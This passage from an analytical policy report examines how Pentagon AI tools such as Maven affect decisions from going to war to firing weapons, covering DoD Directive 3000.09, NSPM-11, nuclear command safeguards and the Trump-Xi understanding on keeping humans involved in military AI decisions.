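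The tools' main contribution to choosing a campaign option is checking plans against supplies, which GAO documented at Central Command. Planners see the result on their screens, while the commander usually sees a recommendation from the staff. The Secretary and the President see whatever the commander and the Chairman bring them. General Reed's claim of faster transport options is only an assertion. There is no public case of a machine-drafted plan reaching the President.

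Delegation is the decision with the least evidence that the tools play a part. The 2024 requirements and the 2022 strategy describe what the Pentagon wants, but no official has described a working tool that moves permissions from one officer to another. The rules for Iran are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether leaders let lower-ranking officers approve more strikes because Maven could process more targets.

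The evidence is strongest for target approval. Targeting staffs, lawyers and approving officers worked with Maven during Epic Fury, though it is unknown how many of the 13,000 targets began as software suggestions. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that software for sharing information is fundamentally different from software for command and control, and worried that the Pentagon could start "doing targeting off of it" instead of handing Maven's candidates to people for review. Some targets, such as a head of state, go up to the President, but it is not public whether he saw any of them in Maven.

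When a crew fires, the tools have supplied the target's location and the weapon to use. A crew launching a cruise missile from a ship can't see the target building and has to trust everyone who handled the file. Stanley has said that a commander can go from finding a target to acting on it within one system, but there is no public evidence that Maven itself releases weapons.

| Decision | What the tools supply | Who sees it | Evidence |
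|---|---|---|---|
| Begin hostilities | Warnings, positions of forces, supply figures | Commands and Joint Staff; the President, by Stanley's account | Documented: Joint Staff has Maven. Asserted: it serves the President. Absent: any AI role in his decision |
| Choose a campaign option | Supply checks, transport options, draft plans | Planners; leaders see it through briefings | Documented: supply checks. Asserted: faster plans. Absent: a machine-drafted plan put to the President |
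| Delegate authority | Possibly a record of who may approve what | Not public | Documented: the requirement. Absent: a working tool |
| Approve a target | Candidate targets, rankings, matching weapons | Targeting staffs, lawyers, approving officers | Documented: wartime use. Asserted: better accuracy. Absent: the share of targets that software proposed |
| Fire | Target data for the crew | Unit commanders and crews | Asserted: one system from target to strike. Absent: any case of Maven releasing a weapon |

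### Influence from below

The tools could shape national decisions without any president seeing them. This is an inference, because no public study has traced such influence from a tool's output to the White House.

Only a small part of what a headquarters' software flags goes up the chain of command, and what it flags depends on which sites the staff chose to monitor, perhaps years earlier. Suppose the software monitors 900 sites in one country and 100 in another, and each site has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day. The first country would produce about nine false alarms a day and the second about one. A summary that counted alerts by country would make the first look nine times as busy, even if both were quiet.

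The tools also affect which options are ready when leaders meet. CJADC2 helps officers prepare military moves, but diplomats have no equivalent for reaching agreements faster. In February Trump's envoys told him that they could probably negotiate something with Iran but would need months, while the military could begin within a day or two of his order. AI didn't create that gap, since the forces were already in place, but software that shortens only military preparations will widen it.

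A commander who finds a launcher sooner can ask sooner for permission to strike it. If the staff takes two hours instead of two days to confirm the launcher and draft a plan, the President has to answer without two days of news, intercepted messages and phone calls, and so knows much less about what the other side intends. He can refuse, but he may have to do so several times a week, each time after an officer tells him that the launcher will move that night.

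A president tired of requests for permission to strike may let a regional commander attack any launcher that is preparing to fire. This is a sensible rule if missiles could hit American troops within minutes, but the decision to begin hostilities may then depend on what counts as "preparing to fire". If software applies that label and an officer accepts it, the classification has started a war that the President authorized in advance.

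Faster staff work can also let leaders decide later. If a staff needs weeks to build a target list, a president who wants a large opening attack has to commit people to planning it early, and the delay gives skeptics time to object. In Bloomberg's account of Epic Fury, the order for a large assault came only days before the war, which suggests that this constraint has weakened. Some of it remains because carriers, aircraft and air defenses still take weeks to move. Trump's build-up took weeks and was visible to anyone with satellite pictures.

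### What the autonomous weapons directive covers

The best-known Pentagon rule on AI and force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need. Section 1061 of a defense bill in the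 U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the Secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days and give the reason.

The directive applies to weapons, so it covers little of what Maven does. When software proposes a target, an officer approves it and a ship fires a missile, the directive covers the missile but not the software. It also doesn't cover the choice of a campaign plan or the decision to go to war. Of the five decisions, it covers only firing and, where a weapon selects its own targets, part of target approval.

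CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of this gap by treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system itself. The software's designers would then have to show that people could exercise judgment over the whole chain. That's a good idea for targeting, though it wouldn't cover software that drafts war plans. Senior officials also can't review software that changes every few days, so the rule would have to cover new functions and exempt routine updates.

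Others doubt that definitions are the main problem. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing terms, which people still interpret differently. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* calls for building human control into the systems themselves. This would work better for a drone than for a headquarters, where software can require an officer to approve a decision but can't ensure that the officer has thought about it.

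In June 2026, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and required it to review the text every year afterwards. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so this section describes the January 2023 version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in June that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

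NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that this places accountability inside the chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. A commander is the right person to answer for a strike, but one who judges his own use of the software has little reason to publish its mistakes.

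The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill, finished on 10 June, would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The committee gave the testing to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The records could eventually show how often software proposes the targets that people approve, but not how often it proposes the plans.

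### Nuclear weapons

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no rule lets a machine do it. The harder question is how much AI may do before and after he decides.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement issued under President Biden, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and assessments. Congress adopted a somewhat narrower policy in the defense act for fiscal 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the President's nuclear decisions. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

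Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, came with a framework that banned removing the human from those actions. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in NSPM-11, which most likely includes the framework. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and no clear public ban has replaced the old one. A ban may return in the memorandum's classified annex or in the policy on AI governance that Trump ordered with it, and there's no sign that the administration wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The privacy advocacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes NSPM-11 more broadly for paying "lip service" to rights and laws.

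The Senate draft would restore part of the ban by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and the draft wouldn't prohibit using AI for attack warnings either. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent. After officers have detected and assessed a launch, a president might have about ten minutes to decide. Software that classified the launch as an attack would comply with the Senate text because the president would still make the decision, but much of his information would come from that software.

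One of the 2022 strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with JADC2. This makes sense because conventional and nuclear forces share some satellites and radars, and a president in a crisis would need to understand both. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, took part in the first GIDE and is due to be linked to the Joint Fires Network. There is no public evidence that Maven is connected to the systems that carry a launch order. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then Strategic Command's head, said that AI would help his command make decisions but must never make them.

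The direction of a link affects how far an error can spread. If Maven only receives a copy of the nuclear warning data, an error in Maven can't change that data, although officers could still misread the copy. If information also flows from Maven into the warning system, one mistake could appear in both. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got onto NORAD's live displays and showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers could check the satellites and radars directly because those sensors had a separate route to them. They found no missiles and stood down within minutes. A shared picture is safest for nuclear warning if officers can always check the sensors separately.

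### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said this in a television interview after returning from China, according to AsiaOne's 2026 article of the same title.

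Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

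Involvement is a weaker standard than control. An officer who clicks "approve" 300 times in a shift is involved in 300 decisions but may not control any of them. Both countries could probably claim that they already meet the weaker standard. Neither could check the other's compliance, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer read a file.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding, as Bessent described it, covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. It could still be useful if officials build on it, for instance by agreeing that neither side will let software authorize a response to a suspected attack, or by explaining to each other how their warning systems keep a person in charge.

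### Whether the tools leave leaders time to think

General VanHerck argues for the tools on the grounds that early information gives leaders more time and more options. This applies to presidents as much as to commanders. A president who learns of a build-up at the last minute may see only two choices, to strike or to absorb an attack.

Published criticism focuses on targeting, as in the congressional hearing that Oliverio covered and Klare's report on the shrinking time for human review. The same worry applies to national leaders. If staffs can finish strike plans in hours, leaders may start discussing which plan to choose before they have discussed whether to strike.

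Both arguments can be right about the same crisis. Suppose a rival's missiles will be ready to fire in 72 hours. The time left for a decision is

*t* = *w* − *s* − *r*,

where *w* is the time until the missiles are ready, *s* is the time the staff takes to notice them and *r* is the time it needs to prepare a response. Without the tools, *s* is 24 hours and *r* is 36, which leaves 12 hours. With them, *s* is 2 and *r* is 10, which leaves 60 hours. On these invented figures the President has five times as long, as VanHerck would predict.

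But if the President decides as soon as the strike plan is ready, the tools cut the time diplomats have to try something else from 36 hours to 10. The tools also give the President 60 hours, but in this case those hours go unused.

VanHerck is therefore right about the time available to leaders, but the critics may be right about how much of it they use. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles before most were ready to fire, and President Kennedy waited six days to announce his response. On the first day, many of his advisers favored an air strike. Their discussions, and the Air Force's admission that it couldn't guarantee destroying every missile, helped persuade him to choose a naval blockade instead. The early photographs gave Kennedy time to deliberate, but he also had to be willing to use it.

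Epic Fury doesn't fit either side of the argument well. Sixteen days passed between Netanyahu's presentation and Trump's order, so a rush of machine-made options can't explain the absence of debate. Earlier and better information wouldn't have helped much, because the President had received the warnings and discounted them. The size of his planning group and his own confidence seem to have mattered more than any display.

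If the White House wanted to benefit from the extra time, it could require the State Department to attach an alternative to every strike plan before the plan goes to the President for approval, except when an attack is under way. This would add a few hours in most crises, whereas the tools are supposed to save days.

### Evidence that would favor each side

VanHerck's argument needs support from real cases with documented timelines. The Pentagon could declassify a case in which a software alert gave officials days more warning than they would otherwise have had, and they used those days for a diplomatic move. Several such cases, together with the number of alerts that led nowhere, would be strong support. A case in which an alert only got ships moving sooner would count for less, since the other side may respond by sending ships of its own.

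The critics' argument would gain support if White House records showed that the time between an alert and a decision had shrunk as Maven spread, or that leaders more often saw finished strike plans before any diplomatic option. More requests for strike authority, or leaders delegating more of it in advance, would also support the argument. Historians usually get such records decades later, but an inspector general with the right clearances could examine them now.

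An experiment could separate the effect of early warning from the effect of having strike plans ready, which real crises mix together. Teams of former officials would face the same crisis, with half warned early and half warned late. Within each half, some teams would have finished strike plans from the start and the others would have to ask for them. Researchers would record how long each team talked, whether it considered options short of force and what it chose. The 2024 study that compared experts with language models recruited 214 people. That many people would make 53 teams of four, or about 13 for each combination of warning and plans, which is enough to detect only a large effect. Former officials may also behave more carefully in a game than a president does in office.

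Congress could settle what Stanley meant much more quickly by asking the Pentagon whether the President has ever looked at Maven's display, whether his briefings identify the figures that came from it, and whether any option he received began as the software's output. The Pentagon could answer yes or no to each question without revealing a target or a plan.
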